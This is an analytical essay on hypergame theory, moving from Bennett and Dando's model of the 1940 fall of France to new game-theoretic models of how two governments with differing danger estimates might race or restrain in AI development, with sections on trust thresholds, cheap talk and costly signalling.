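In 1979, Bennett and Malcolm Dando published the best-known hypergame, a study of the German invasion of France in 1940. The French command expected Germany either to attack the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the Franco-German border, or to come through Belgium in the north. They thought the Ardennes, the wooded hills between the two, were too difficult for a major attack.

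Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, reconstructs the two perceived games. Higher numbers are better, and Germany's payoff comes first. The French saw this game:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France moves north |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The best outcome for France was a German assault on a reinforced Maginot Line, and the worst was a German attack in the north while French reinforcements were in the south. Germany did better in the north whatever France did, with a payoff of 4 rather than 1 in one case and 3 rather than 2 in the other. France's best reply to an attack in the north was to move north, which gave it 2 instead of 1. The French solution was therefore for both armies to go north.

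The Germans saw one more option for each side:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France moves north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both commands had seen this larger game, the equilibrium would have been a German attack in the north with the French ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes. Germany would have gained nothing by attacking through the Ardennes, where its payoff against a prepared France is only 2. But Bennett and Dando assumed that German intelligence knew the French plan, so only the middle column mattered to Germany. In that column, Germany's payoff is 5 for attacking through the Ardennes, 3 for the north and 2 for the Maginot Line.

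When the two solutions are combined, France moves north and Germany attacks through the Ardennes. This is Germany's best outcome and France's worst, and it doesn't appear in the French table. The hypergame is level 2 because Germany knew the two sides were playing different games and France did not.

Historians had often blamed the defeat on the incompetence of the French command. Bennett and Dando replied that the French plan was sound as game theory, because it dealt with every German move that the French thought possible. The two commands also agreed about values. The two payoffs in each cell add up to 5, so whatever was good for one side was equally bad for the other, and both sides knew it. The French were mistaken about which moves were available to Germany. Analysing the two-by-two game more carefully would only have made them surer of their plan, whereas adding one row would have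 changed it. By these figures, preparing for the Ardennes does as well as moving north against the other two attacks and much better against the third. Real generals with too few divisions would probably have had to weaken their defences elsewhere to prepare for it.

Fraser and Hipel analysed the campaign again in 1984 with a different test of stability. They found two possible outcomes, which Brumley's program reproduces. Germany attacks through the Ardennes in both, while France either moves north or defends the Maginot Line. Germany's choice therefore seems to depend less on the model's details than France's does.

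### Modelling the arms race itself

Three years after their study of France, Bennett and Dando (1982) applied the method to the arms race of their own day in *The arms race as a hypergame*. They set out several simple models of the perceptions that might explain each side's behaviour. One possibility they considered was that each side acts mainly out of genuine fear of the other, and they asked why such a cycle of distrust is so hard to break. Their answer, which resembles their verdict on the French generals, was that many bad decisions come from defining the problem poorly, or "asking the wrong question", rather than from incompetent analysis.

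A small example by Chaib-draa shows how fear alone can produce a race. Two companies each rank peaceful coexistence first, but each believes that the other will be aggressive whatever happens. In terms of racing and restraint, both players have the payoffs of a stag hunt, and each credits its rival with those of a prisoner's dilemma. State A's perceived game then looks like this, with A's payoff first:

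| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A most prefers that both states restrain themselves. But it mistakenly thinks racing is B's dominant choice, so it expects a payoff of 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, and it races. B reasons the same way about A. Each then sees its rival race, as it expected, so mutual racing is a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. Without these mistaken beliefs, both could have restrained themselves and received 4 instead of 2.

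Correcting the errors would make mutual restraint possible but not guarantee it, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Chaib-draa considers a go-between who knows what both sides really want. If both believe the go-between, they cooperate. If only one does, it restrains itself while the other, still fearful, attacks, and the trusting side gets its worst outcome. A better-informed government may therefore be no safer if its rival is still misinformed. Chaib-draa's proposed remedy is that a player should revise its opinion of a rival only once it is assured that the rival sees it correctly too.

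### Hypergames and Bayesian games

Ten years before Bennett, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) offered another way to model players who are unsure about the game. In a Bayesian game, each player has one of several possible types, which differ in their payoffs and beliefs, and assigns probabilities to the other players' possible types. This became the standard approach in economics, which raises the question of what hypergames add.

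Sasaki and Kijima show how to turn any simple hypergame, one in which each player has a single perceived game, into a Bayesian game. The analyst adds any player missing from a perceived game, with staying out as that player's only choice, and adds any missing choice with a payoff so low that nobody would take it. The perceived games then differ only in their payoffs, and each becomes a type in the Bayesian game.

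In the Bayesian version of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken example, A is a prisoner's-dilemma type who is certain that B is one too, and B is a chicken type who is certain that A is also a chicken type. Each gives zero probability to the actual situation. Economists normally assume that players' beliefs all derive from one shared set of probabilities, but no such set exists here. If that assumption is dropped, players make the same choices in the hyper Nash equilibria as their actual types make in the equilibria of the Bayesian game.

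The translation does not always work in the other direction. A simple hypergame cannot represent a government that thinks there is a 30 percent chance its rival holds the arms-race view, because each player in it is certain of its own picture. Bayesian games are better for modelling a government that knows it is unsure. According to Brumley, Bennett objected that such models are unrealistic because real decision-makers do not work out probabilities for their opponents' preferences. That may be true, but a hypergame avoids the problem only by setting every probability at zero or one, which can be less accurate than a rough guess.

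Hypergames have a clearer advantage when a player has never thought of some possibility. The Bayesian translation treats a missing choice as one that the player knows about and has dismissed. Sasaki points out that this requires players to be aware of everything relevant, whereas a hypergame can represent unawareness directly. Sasaki and Kijima argue that the distinction makes no difference to a game played once, but can matter a great deal afterwards. A player who discovers a new choice may decide that it is rather good for the rival, but the translated game has already given that choice a terrible payoff.

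France in 1940 is not a clean example of this advantage. Brumley writes that the French disregarded the Ardennes because they believed an attack there was infeasible, which is close to what the Bayesian version assumes. A hypergame would look the same if they had never considered the Ardennes, because the row for that attack is missing in both cases. The difference matters to anyone trying to correct a player's view of the game. A government that has overlooked the possibility of an attack on its nearly finished AI project needs only to hear of it, while one that has considered and dismissed it will want evidence.

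### Explaining anything after the event

The main objection to hypergames is that they can make almost any decision look rational. Bennett designed the method for studying past conflicts, where the analyst already knows the outcome. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) describes how analysts define the game each side perceived to show that it chose rationally. If analysts are free to choose that game, the explanation cannot fail, so it explains very little.

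Trencsenyi has written a program that shows the problem by running the method backwards. The user supplies a game and an outcome, and the program searches for perceived games that would justify the outcome. The strict version requires the outcome to be a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game, which is also the test for a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. The weak version requires only that each player's choice belong to some equilibrium of that player's perceived game.

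Trencsenyi first asked the program to justify mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Players could be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative, and could hold beliefs about which of these the other player was. Even under the strict test, four perceived games made cooperation an equilibrium. Each player could perceive any of the four, which gave 16 level 2 hypergames. All 16 fit the behaviour equally well, so someone who saw only that both players had cooperated could not tell which was right.

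Changing a player's preferences can also alter the result considerably. Fraser and Hipel's model of the Cuban missile crisis has two equilibria, and the Soviet Union withdraws its missiles in both. When Brumley reordered the Soviet preferences to make the Soviet Union more aggressive, the program found three equilibria. In one, the missiles stay in Cuba under an American blockade; in another, the Soviet Union withdraws them after an airstrike; and in the third, it escalates the conflict.

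The best reply is that an analyst can rarely choose everything. For the fall of France, Trencsenyi kept Bennett and Dando's payoffs and the French two-option game, and used the program to find which German beliefs about French options would justify the Ardennes attack. Even under the weak test, the only such belief was that France would move north and do nothing else. If Germany had thought France might also defend the Maginot Line or counter-attack in the Ardennes, the attack would not have been an equilibrium choice. Historians can check this specific claim about German beliefs against the German command's records.

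This reply is only as good as the restrictions. Bennett and Dando chose their payoffs nearly forty years after the event, and other payoffs might have allowed other German beliefs. A hypergame is more convincing when the perceived games rest on evidence from before the decision, such as war plans or intelligence reports. Some newer uses of the method meet this standard by design. The 49 studies that Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed come from fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, and many concern deception. Someone who plants a decoy on a computer network decides beforehand what the attacker should see, and can then test whether the attacker behaves as the model predicts.

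## What happens when one state sees an arms race and the other a shared danger

No published study appears to treat the AI race as a hypergame. The survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues began with 380 search results in April 2026 and sorts its studies into six fields, none of which is arms races or AI policy. The nearest precedent is Bennett and Dando's work on the Cold War arms race.

The hypergame below is therefore new. It uses the three sets of payoffs already worked out from the RAND model. The racing advantage d is 2.4, and the states disagree only about the danger. The table repeats each state's own payoffs.

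| View | c | k | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-race | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Stag-hunt | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3.4 | −1.4 | 1 |
| Mutual-suicide | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3.4 | −1.4 | −2 |

### A disagreement that nobody has noticed

Suppose State A holds the arms-race view, State B holds the stag-hunt view, and each assumes the other shares its view. A sees a prisoner's dilemma and expects both states to race, so it races. B sees a stag hunt and expects A to recognize that joint restraint is best for everyone, so it restrains.

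A then races alone. By their own estimates, A gets 7.4 instead of the 5 it expected, and B gets −1.4 instead of 6. Both have met a strategic surprise, but only B does worse than it expected.

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so B could have expected A to race and raced too. A would then have received 5 and B 1, and neither would have been surprised. B does worst when it misreads A and trusts it.

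This situation is unlikely to last if B can see what A is doing. B held back only because it thought A would too, so it will start to race once it learns otherwise. A learns that B does not act like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, but A has no reason to change course because racing is its best choice whatever B does.

### A disagreement that the alarmed state knows about

Now suppose that B knows A's view from the start. Here are the payoffs by each state's own estimate, with A's first:

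| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 3.4 |
| **A races** | 7.4, −1.4 | 5, 1 |

B can see that A will race whatever B does. Restraint would then give B −1.4 and racing would give it 1, so B races too, in self-defence. A gets 5 and B gets 1, although each values joint restraint at 6. Only A is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the result looks like one for both. B would keep an agreement if it were sure that A was keeping it, while A would be tempted to cheat.

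A remains mistaken about B because B raced, as A had expected. Officials in A could sincerely cite this as proof that B had never taken the danger seriously.

Once A is racing, B's fear of catastrophe (c) doesn't affect its decision to join, because c is the same whether or not B races. Only k, the danger that a second racer adds, could deter B.

If B holds the mutual-suicide view, k is 3. B then gets −1.4 from restraint and −2 from racing, so it restrains even though it knows that A is racing. A gets 7.4. Abraham and colleagues observe that in every game they analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. A large enough k removes that incentive.

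Whether k could be so large depends partly on what a losing project can still do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents every later one, so only the winner's AI matters. In a comment under the essay, the teacher drops this assumption. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, joint restraint becomes the only equilibrium over a range of high risk estimates.

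Even with k at 3, B prefers restraint only slightly, since the two payoffs differ by 0.6. B assumes that a slow state has a 20 percent chance of beating a fast one. If it thought the chance was 10 percent, d would rise to 3.2 and B would race. A state that refuses to join a race must therefore be very afraid of a second racer and still have some hope of winning without racing.

### Two alarmed states that misread each other

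In the last case, both states hold the stag-hunt view, but each believes that the other holds the arms-race view. Each thinks it is in B's position in the table above, where racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it −1.4, so it races. Both get 1, though each would have got 6 if neither had raced.

This is a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each believes the other prefers to race. It has the same structure as Chaib-draa's example of two fearful companies and is just as stable, because neither state is surprised by what the other does.

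An alarmed government cannot easily tell whether its rival wants to race or is equally alarmed. In both cases, it believes the rival sees an arms race, so it races in self-defence, and the rival then races as predicted. If the rival is equally alarmed, correcting the mistaken belief on both sides makes joint restraint possible. If the rival does want to race, better information about it will not help, and joint restraint requires changing the rival's estimate of the danger or its reward for winning.

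### Whose choice depends on the rival

The next table shows how much a state expects to gain by racing instead of restraining. A negative number means that restraint is better.

| View | If the rival restrains (d − c) | If the rival races (d − k) |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-race | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag-hunt | −2.6 | 2.4 |
| Mutual-suicide | −2.6 | −0.6 |

Only the stag-hunt row contains both a positive and a negative number, so only a state with the stag-hunt view acts on its belief about its rival. A strong suspicion can lead it to the same choice as certainty would. A state with the arms-race view races, and one with the mutual-suicide view shows restraint, whatever it believes about its rival. The rival may surprise either of these states, but a correct belief would not have changed what they did.

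(A state that sees chicken also acts on its beliefs, but news that its rival was racing would make it stop.)

Persuading only one government that AI is dangerous therefore has limited effect. Suppose both states start with the arms-race view and B's leaders come to believe that c is 5. If they know A's leaders are unconvinced, B keeps racing and an outside observer sees no change. If they wrongly assume A's leaders have been persuaded too, B stops alone. Even persuading both governments is not enough if each doubts that the other has changed its mind.

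### Revealing the disagreement

When B discovers that A does not share its fears, B starts racing too. With k at zero, this does not make a catastrophe more likely or worse. B gains 2.4 because its chance of winning rises from 20 to 50 percent, and A loses 2.4 because its chance falls from 80 to 50 percent, so the discovery only redistributes the losses from the race.

When k is above zero, a second state joining the race adds to both states' losses. If c is 5 and k is 1, B still sees a stag hunt. Joining the race then raises B's payoff from −1.4 to 0 and lowers A's from 3.4 to 0. If k is really 3 but B believes it is zero, B joins to defend itself, but its payoff falls from −1.4 to −2 and both states end up worse off.

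A therefore benefits if B remains ignorant. In all three views, a state does better when its rival holds back, whatever the state itself does. A government that intends to race has as much reason to express concern about AI safety as one that intends to hold back, so such statements alone are weak evidence of what a government intends.

Still, the two governments need not avoid the subject. While A races alone, it expects 7.4 and has no interest in an agreement. Once B races too, A expects 5, but an agreement that neither side could break would give it 6. B's discovery therefore gives A a reason to negotiate, although A would want to cheat if it could.

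A might also wonder why B is so worried. If A came to believe there was more than a 35 percent chance that c was 5 rather than 1, its average estimate of c would pass 2.4 and A would hold the stag-hunt view. If both governments split the difference, each would put c at 3 and both would prefer joint restraint. A hypergame takes each side's view as given, so it leaves out this kind of learning. In practice, A would have some reason for suspicion, since B gains if A slows down and so might exaggerate the danger.

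### When one of the states is wrong

So far each state has judged the outcome by its own estimate of the payoffs, but the two estimates cannot both be right. The next table gives the payoffs the states would really receive, with A's first.

| Situation | Choices | By each state's own estimate | If c is 5 and k is 0 | If c is 5 and k is 3 | If c is 1 and k is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed disagreement | only A races | 7.4, −1.4 | 3.4, −1.4 | 3.4, −1.4 | 7.4, 2.6 |
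| Known disagreement, B holds the stag-hunt view | both race | 5, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 5, 5 |
| Known disagreement, B holds the mutual-suicide view | only A races | 7.4, −1.4 | 3.4, −1.4 | 3.4, −1.4 | 7.4, 2.6 |
| Mutual misreading | both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 5, 5 |

If c is really 5, A has harmed itself by racing alone. It believes it has gained 1.4 over joint restraint, but it has lost 2.6. B was willing to restrain, so A could have had 6 by doing the same. A's error harms B even more, reducing B's payoff from 6 to −1.4.

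If c is really 1 and k is zero, B is the one that has made a serious mistake. It gets 2.6 by holding back while A races, when it could have had 5 by racing too. B gave up a better chance of winning without reducing the danger, since A's racing alone was enough to cause it. The two states would still have done slightly better by restraining together, with 6 each.

When the disagreement is known and one state sees a stag hunt, both states race whether c is 1 or 5. If B learned the true value of c, nothing would change unless A learned it too. The value of k matters more for B's immediate decision, since B should stay out of the race if k is 3 and join if k is zero.

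It may never become clear who was right, because c is an expected loss. An expected loss of 5 could mean a 10 percent chance of losing 50. The race would then end without catastrophe nine times out of ten, and in those cases A's leaders would probably say their critics had been alarmist.

### Estimates of 1, 3 and 10

The model of Roussel and colleagues is a check on these results because it derives the danger differently. Its thresholds for C, the loss from a catastrophe, were about 1.6 and 8.9 for two equally capable states when the winner's advantage W was 1 and uncertainty σ was 0.1.

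Consider governments that put C at 1, 3 and 10. The model's payoff formula gives each of them these expectations:

| Estimate of C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | arms-race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | stag-hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | mutual-suicide |

The same four outcomes follow. If A estimates C at 1 and B estimates it at 3 without noticing the disagreement, A races alone and expects 0.57, while B is left with −0.19. If B knows A's estimate, both race, and A values the result at 0.28 and B at −0.03. A state that estimates C at 10 holds back even when it knows the other will race. If both states estimate C at 3 but each thinks the other estimates it at 1, both race and get −0.03 each, when they could have had 0.50 each.

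Revealing the disagreement always does harm in this model, because a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from about 12 percent to 15 percent. If C is really 3, B gains about 0.16 by joining the race and A loses more than twice as much. As in the RAND version, a lone racer that underestimates the danger hurts itself, getting 0.33 instead of the 0.50 it would have got from a joint pause. If C is really 1, a state that pauses alone gets 0.06 instead of the 0.28 it would have got by racing.

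The case for pausing alone can be weak even when a government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as victory is good (a C of 10). Its payoffs of −1.04 and −1.08 differ by only 0.04, in a model where victory is worth 1. Most of the harm comes from the first state's racing, which the second state cannot stop by pausing.

Two governments can also play different games while agreeing about C. With σ at 0.2, a sprint is less likely to succeed, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If both governments put C at 3, one that puts σ at 0.2 pauses whatever its rival does, while one that puts σ at 0.1 holds the stag-hunt view. If both put C at 1, the government with σ at 0.1 is more confident in a sprint and races regardless, while the one with σ at 0.2 would rather pause together.

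### If the states can respond to each other

Although governments choose repeatedly, three of the four situations above are stable once the states know what to expect from each other's actions. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that adding more levels of belief need not disturb such equilibria. The fourth situation, the unnoticed disagreement, lasts only until B finds out that A is racing or until AGI arrives.

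Repeated play does change one result. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called grim trigger, in which both states restrain until one of them races, and then both race for good. If the returns from ordinary AI are the same at either pace, their condition for this arrangement to hold reduces to

c > h × d

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. With c at 1 and d at 2.4, the condition holds whenever h is below about 42 percent. Two states with the arms-race view can therefore restrain themselves, which is impossible if they choose only once.

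The agreement holds because a state that cheats has a head start for only one round. If h, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, is 10 percent, a state that breaks the agreement can expect 6 − 1 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 5.24, which is less than the 6 it gets by keeping it. The agreement also survives if the rival takes up to five rounds to notice the cheating. If the rival takes six, there is a 47 percent chance that AGI arrives while the cheating state is still racing alone, and that state can expect more from cheating than from keeping the agreement.

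So in repeated play, a state with the arms-race view does care about its rival's view. It might restrain itself against a stag-hunt state, whose best response would be to race too. It has less to fear from a mutual-suicide state, since racing in reply would leave that state 0.6 worse off. A government that would never race therefore has a reason not to reveal this.

The deterrent weakens as AGI gets closer and h rises. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect a pause to be rational only until the gain from more safety work falls below the gain from getting ahead of the rival. Tan models the race as a decision about when to deploy AGI, where the probability that it is safe depends on the date. A worried state there that expects its rival to deploy on a certain day has a reason to deploy just before, so the less worried state can set the timetable for both.

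### If the states have more than two choices

Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third policy, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety, though they expect it to be rational only in a narrow range of conditions. The RAND figures illustrate the effect such a policy could have.

Suppose B can buy more computing power without becoming less careful. This raises its chance of beating a racer from 20 to 35 percent without adding to the danger. With c at 5, B's payoff is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 2 − 5 = −0.2. A mutual-suicide state would choose this over both restraint (−1.4) and racing (−2). A stag-hunt state that puts k at zero would still race, since racing gives it 1. But if it put k at 1.5, racing would give it −0.5, and it would buy the computing power instead.

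A stag-hunt state that discovers its rival is racing therefore need not race too, if it has a safer way to compete. Other choices, such as the sabotage in Root's model, could make matters worse. The distinction between states whose best choice depends on their beliefs and states whose best choice does not still holds with more choices, but a government's best choice may be neither of the original two.

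### If one state is ahead

The cases so far give the two states equal chances when they choose the same pace. A lead changes which view follows from a given estimate of the danger. Take again a leader that would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues then give these views:

| Estimate of C | Leader | Equal states | Laggard |
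|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stag-hunt | arms-race | arms-race |
| 3 | mutual-suicide | stag-hunt | arms-race |
| 10 | mutual-suicide | mutual-suicide | stag-hunt |

If the leader estimates C at 1 and the laggard estimates it at 10, both see a stag hunt, so they could both hold back even though their estimates differ tenfold. If the leader's estimate is 10 and the laggard's is 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

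*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that falling behind leads people to make unsafe choices. In the game, an unsafe choice moves a player 1.5 steps forward and a safe choice moves a player 1 step. Over an average game of nine rounds, a player who always chose the safe option would end up 4.5 steps behind one who always chose the unsafe option.

Leaders are not always more willing to pause, however. Roussel and colleagues assume that a leader keeps its advantage during a pause, whereas in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a joint pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so the leader gives up a race it would probably win. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of races, considers defeat as bad as victory is good, and considers doom nine times as bad as defeat. In the essay's model, it prefers a race to a joint pause if it puts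 the probability of doom below about 8 percent. The laggard would still prefer the joint pause. Whether a lead makes agreement easier therefore depends on whether the agreement preserves the lead.

### If nobody can measure the payoffs

No government can know that restraining alone is worth −1.4, but most of these results don't require it to, because any numbers that keep c and k on the same side of d lead to the same choices. Graded outcomes are not a serious difficulty either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race that allows only victory or defeat, and only catastrophe or safety, but notes that a suitable probability of an extreme outcome can represent a range of less extreme ones.

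Claims about how much one state loses compared with the other are less certain. When B joins the race with k at zero, its gain cancels A's loss only if a point is worth the same to both. A country that expected to be conquered might value its improved chance of winning far more than its rival valued the chance it lost. It is safer to say that B gains and A loses, and that a positive k makes the result worse for both than it would be with k at zero.

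The comparisons may also be hard to make when a government is near a threshold. Suppose that the two governments agree about the danger, both putting c at 3, and disagree only about how much winning is worth. One expects the winner to receive 10 and the loser 2, so its d is 2.4 and it holds the stag-hunt view. The other expects the winner to receive 14 and the loser 2, so its d is 3.6 and it holds the arms-race view.

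*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a similar example of how much rests on values. In its model the game becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom is above

W / (W + D)

where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Two governments could both put the probability at 5 percent and still see different games, and no further research into AI safety would settle which of them was right about the value of winning.

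## How doubt about the rival can start a race

In the hypergames above, each state has a firm belief about its rival, which may be right or wrong. Real governments are usually less sure. Let q now stand for a state's own estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself.

### How much trust restraint requires

A state that races gains the racing advantage d in either case, but it brings on the shared catastrophe cost c only if its rival would have restrained. With k at zero, the expected harm from racing is therefore q × c, and restraint is the better choice when

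q > d/c

If d is 2.4 and c is 5, the threshold is 0.48. At that level of trust, racing and restraint are each worth about 2.15. If k is between zero and d, racing can do harm even when the rival races, and the threshold falls to (d − k)/(c − k).

| Estimate of c | Trust needed if k = 0 | Trust needed if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
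| 10 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

A government that puts c at 3 and k at zero wants joint restraint, but it will race even if it sees a 75% chance that its rival will hold back, because the threshold for restraint is 80%. A government that puts c at 10 will hold back even if it sees only a 25% chance that its rival will do the same.

A more fearful state therefore needs less trust in its rival to hold back, but its fear gives it no new reason to trust that rival. The rival's behaviour depends on its own estimate of c and on how much it trusts the state.

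### How a small doubt spreads

Slight suspicion of a rival can make an arms race certain. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two states that decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both receive a payoff of zero. If only one builds, it gains a small advantage and the other suffers a large loss. Building also has drawbacks, including expense and political and moral objections, and each state knows only how large its own are. A state always arms if its drawbacks are smaller than the advantage of building alone. Otherwise, it is in a stag hunt, where it prefers to build only if its rival does.

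Suppose the loss is 10, the advantage is 0.1, and each state thinks its rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only a state with a cost below 0.1 always arms, and the chance that the rival is such a state is 1.25 percent. For a state with a cost of 0.2, arming avoids a 1.25 percent chance of losing 10, which is worth 0.125, and gives a 98.75 percent chance of gaining 0.1, which is worth about 0.099. The total is about 0.22, which is more than its cost, so it arms too.

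Each state can work this out about the other, so the chance of meeting an armed rival is really 2.8 percent. That is enough to make states with slightly higher costs arm, which raises the chance to 4.7 percent, then 7.1. It reaches about 50 percent after ten rounds of this reasoning and 100 percent after fourteen. Planners in both countries can go through every round before either country has built anything.

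Baliga and Sjöström show that fear spreads to everyone, however small the advantage, if

F(x) × L ≥ x for every possible cost x

where L is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival and F(x) is the share of possible states whose cost is x or less. They call this the multiplier condition. If it fails and the advantage is small enough, peace is possible. Suppose that 1 percent of states always arm and nearly all the others have costs between 4 and 8. A state with a cost of 4 then faces a 1 percent chance of losing 10, and it will not spend 4 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. Fear stops spreading at the first step. The number of nearly indifferent states can thus matter more than the number of aggressive ones.

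In the AI race, the nearly indifferent governments are those that put c only just above d. With c at 2.5 and k at zero, a government needs 96 percent confidence in its rival, so a 5 percent chance that the rival holds the arms-race view is enough to make it race. Its readiness to race then worries governments that put c at 3. A government that puts c at 5 has no reason to race until the chance of facing a racer passes 52 percent.

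For fear to spread, each state must also be unsure how willing the other is to arm. If it were common knowledge that one state had strong reasons not to arm, the other would have little to fear from it, and both could hold back. One government's openness might therefore be enough to prevent a race, if its rival believed what it saw.

### Why saying "we see shared ruin" proves little

A government cannot change q just by telling its rival that it fears catastrophe and wants both countries to hold back, because a state that means to race would gain by saying the same. Baliga and Sjöström trace this point to the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1990 that communication is especially difficult in a stag hunt because each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself.

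In this model, cheap talk (non-binding statements that take no resources to make) can nevertheless prevent most arms races. Before choosing whether to arm, each state announces "Hawk" or "Dove". Very tough states, which have the lowest costs of arming, say Dove because they want their rivals unarmed. Normal states, which have high costs, say Dove sincerely. Fairly tough states, whose costs fall in between, care most about matching what their rivals do, and they say Hawk. If both states say Hawk, each recognizes that the other is willing to hold back, and neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, normal states hold back and very tough ones arm.

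A fairly tough state accepts a lower chance of finding its rival unarmed in order to know what the rival will do. Because these states identify themselves, normal states that hear "Dove" have fewer potential aggressors to worry about, which keeps fear from spreading. With the figures used above, the chance that neither state arms is about 62 percent, compared with zero if they cannot talk. In another 23 percent of cases, a very tough state arms alone against a normal one that trusted it. If the advantage from arming alone is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the chance that neither arms rises to about 85 percent.

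So talk can help, but only if both governments interpret the messages in the same odd way, taking a threat as a sign that the sender is willing to make peace with another state that threatens. The same game also has an equilibrium in which both ignore the messages and arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under a simpler arrangement, in which tough states say Hawk and all others say Dove, an arms race is certain.

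### Spirals and costly signals

A rival can learn more from a state's actions than from its words, but it can also draw the wrong conclusion. In a spiral, each side's defensive measures make the other more afraid. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows that a build-up should frighten even a perfectly rational rival, although political scientists have often attributed spirals to psychological bias.

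Suppose State A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B holds the stag-hunt view and a 30 percent chance that it holds the arms-race view. A also thinks that half of all stag-hunt governments would be frightened enough to race, and that all arms-race governments would race. If A then sees B racing, the probability that B holds the stag-hunt view falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 54 percent. A has made no error, but if B raced only out of fear, A now trusts it less than it deserves. B may not realize this if it assumes that A knows its motives. Kydd's model therefore includes doubt about both what the other side believes and what it wants.

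Restraint can reverse the process if it is a costly signal, an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would have too much to lose by taking it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concludes that such signals work when trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A concession needs enough military importance to be convincing, but a frightened state will not offer one that is very dangerous.

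Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model in which the two states meet twice. The second meeting has these payoffs:

| Player's view | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag-hunt | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Arms-race | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so a small α means that little is at stake. Let t be the probability that the other state holds the stag-hunt view. A state with the arms-race view loses α by pretending to be peaceful in the first meeting, and has a probability t of gaining 2 in the second by exploiting a rival it has fooled. It will not pretend if α is above 2t. A stag-hunt state that shows restraint in the first meeting gains α if its rival also shows restraint and loses α if it does not, and it has a probability t of gaining 2 from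 cooperation in the second. If t is below one half, it will take the risk as long as α is below 2t/(1 − 2t).

Some gap always remains between these limits, which is why Kydd holds that two peaceful states can reassure each other however deep their initial distrust. But the gap narrows quickly as t falls. If t is one third, the first meeting can matter anywhere from two thirds as much as the second to twice as much. If t is 10 percent, α has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25. A government that misjudged its rival's distrust only slightly could offer a concession that proved nothing, or decide that no concession was worth the risk.

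Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums. The mechanism worked roughly as Kydd described. Pairs of stag-hunt players cooperated most in the second meeting when the first had medium stakes. Stag-hunt players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, so such a move revealed little, but they made nearly 85 percent at the highest stakes. Yet cooperation fell well short of the prediction. Even at medium stakes, 60 to 80 percent of stag-hunt pairs failed to cooperate in the second meeting when players began with one-in-three odds of facing a stag-hunt partner. Students playing for a dollar may not represent governments well, but their game was much simpler than diplomacy, and they knew the exact odds.

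Governments may also misread a rival's actions. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is doubt about what a rival wants, from misperception, which is a mistaken view of what it did, and misunderstanding, which is doubt about what it saw or believes. If state A mistakes state B's harmless project for an attempt to race and starts racing in response, B may see this as unprovoked aggression because it does not know about A's mistake. Kydd argued in a 2005 book that such spirals between peaceful states are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated contest these spirals can remain common even when the chance of misperception is close to zero.

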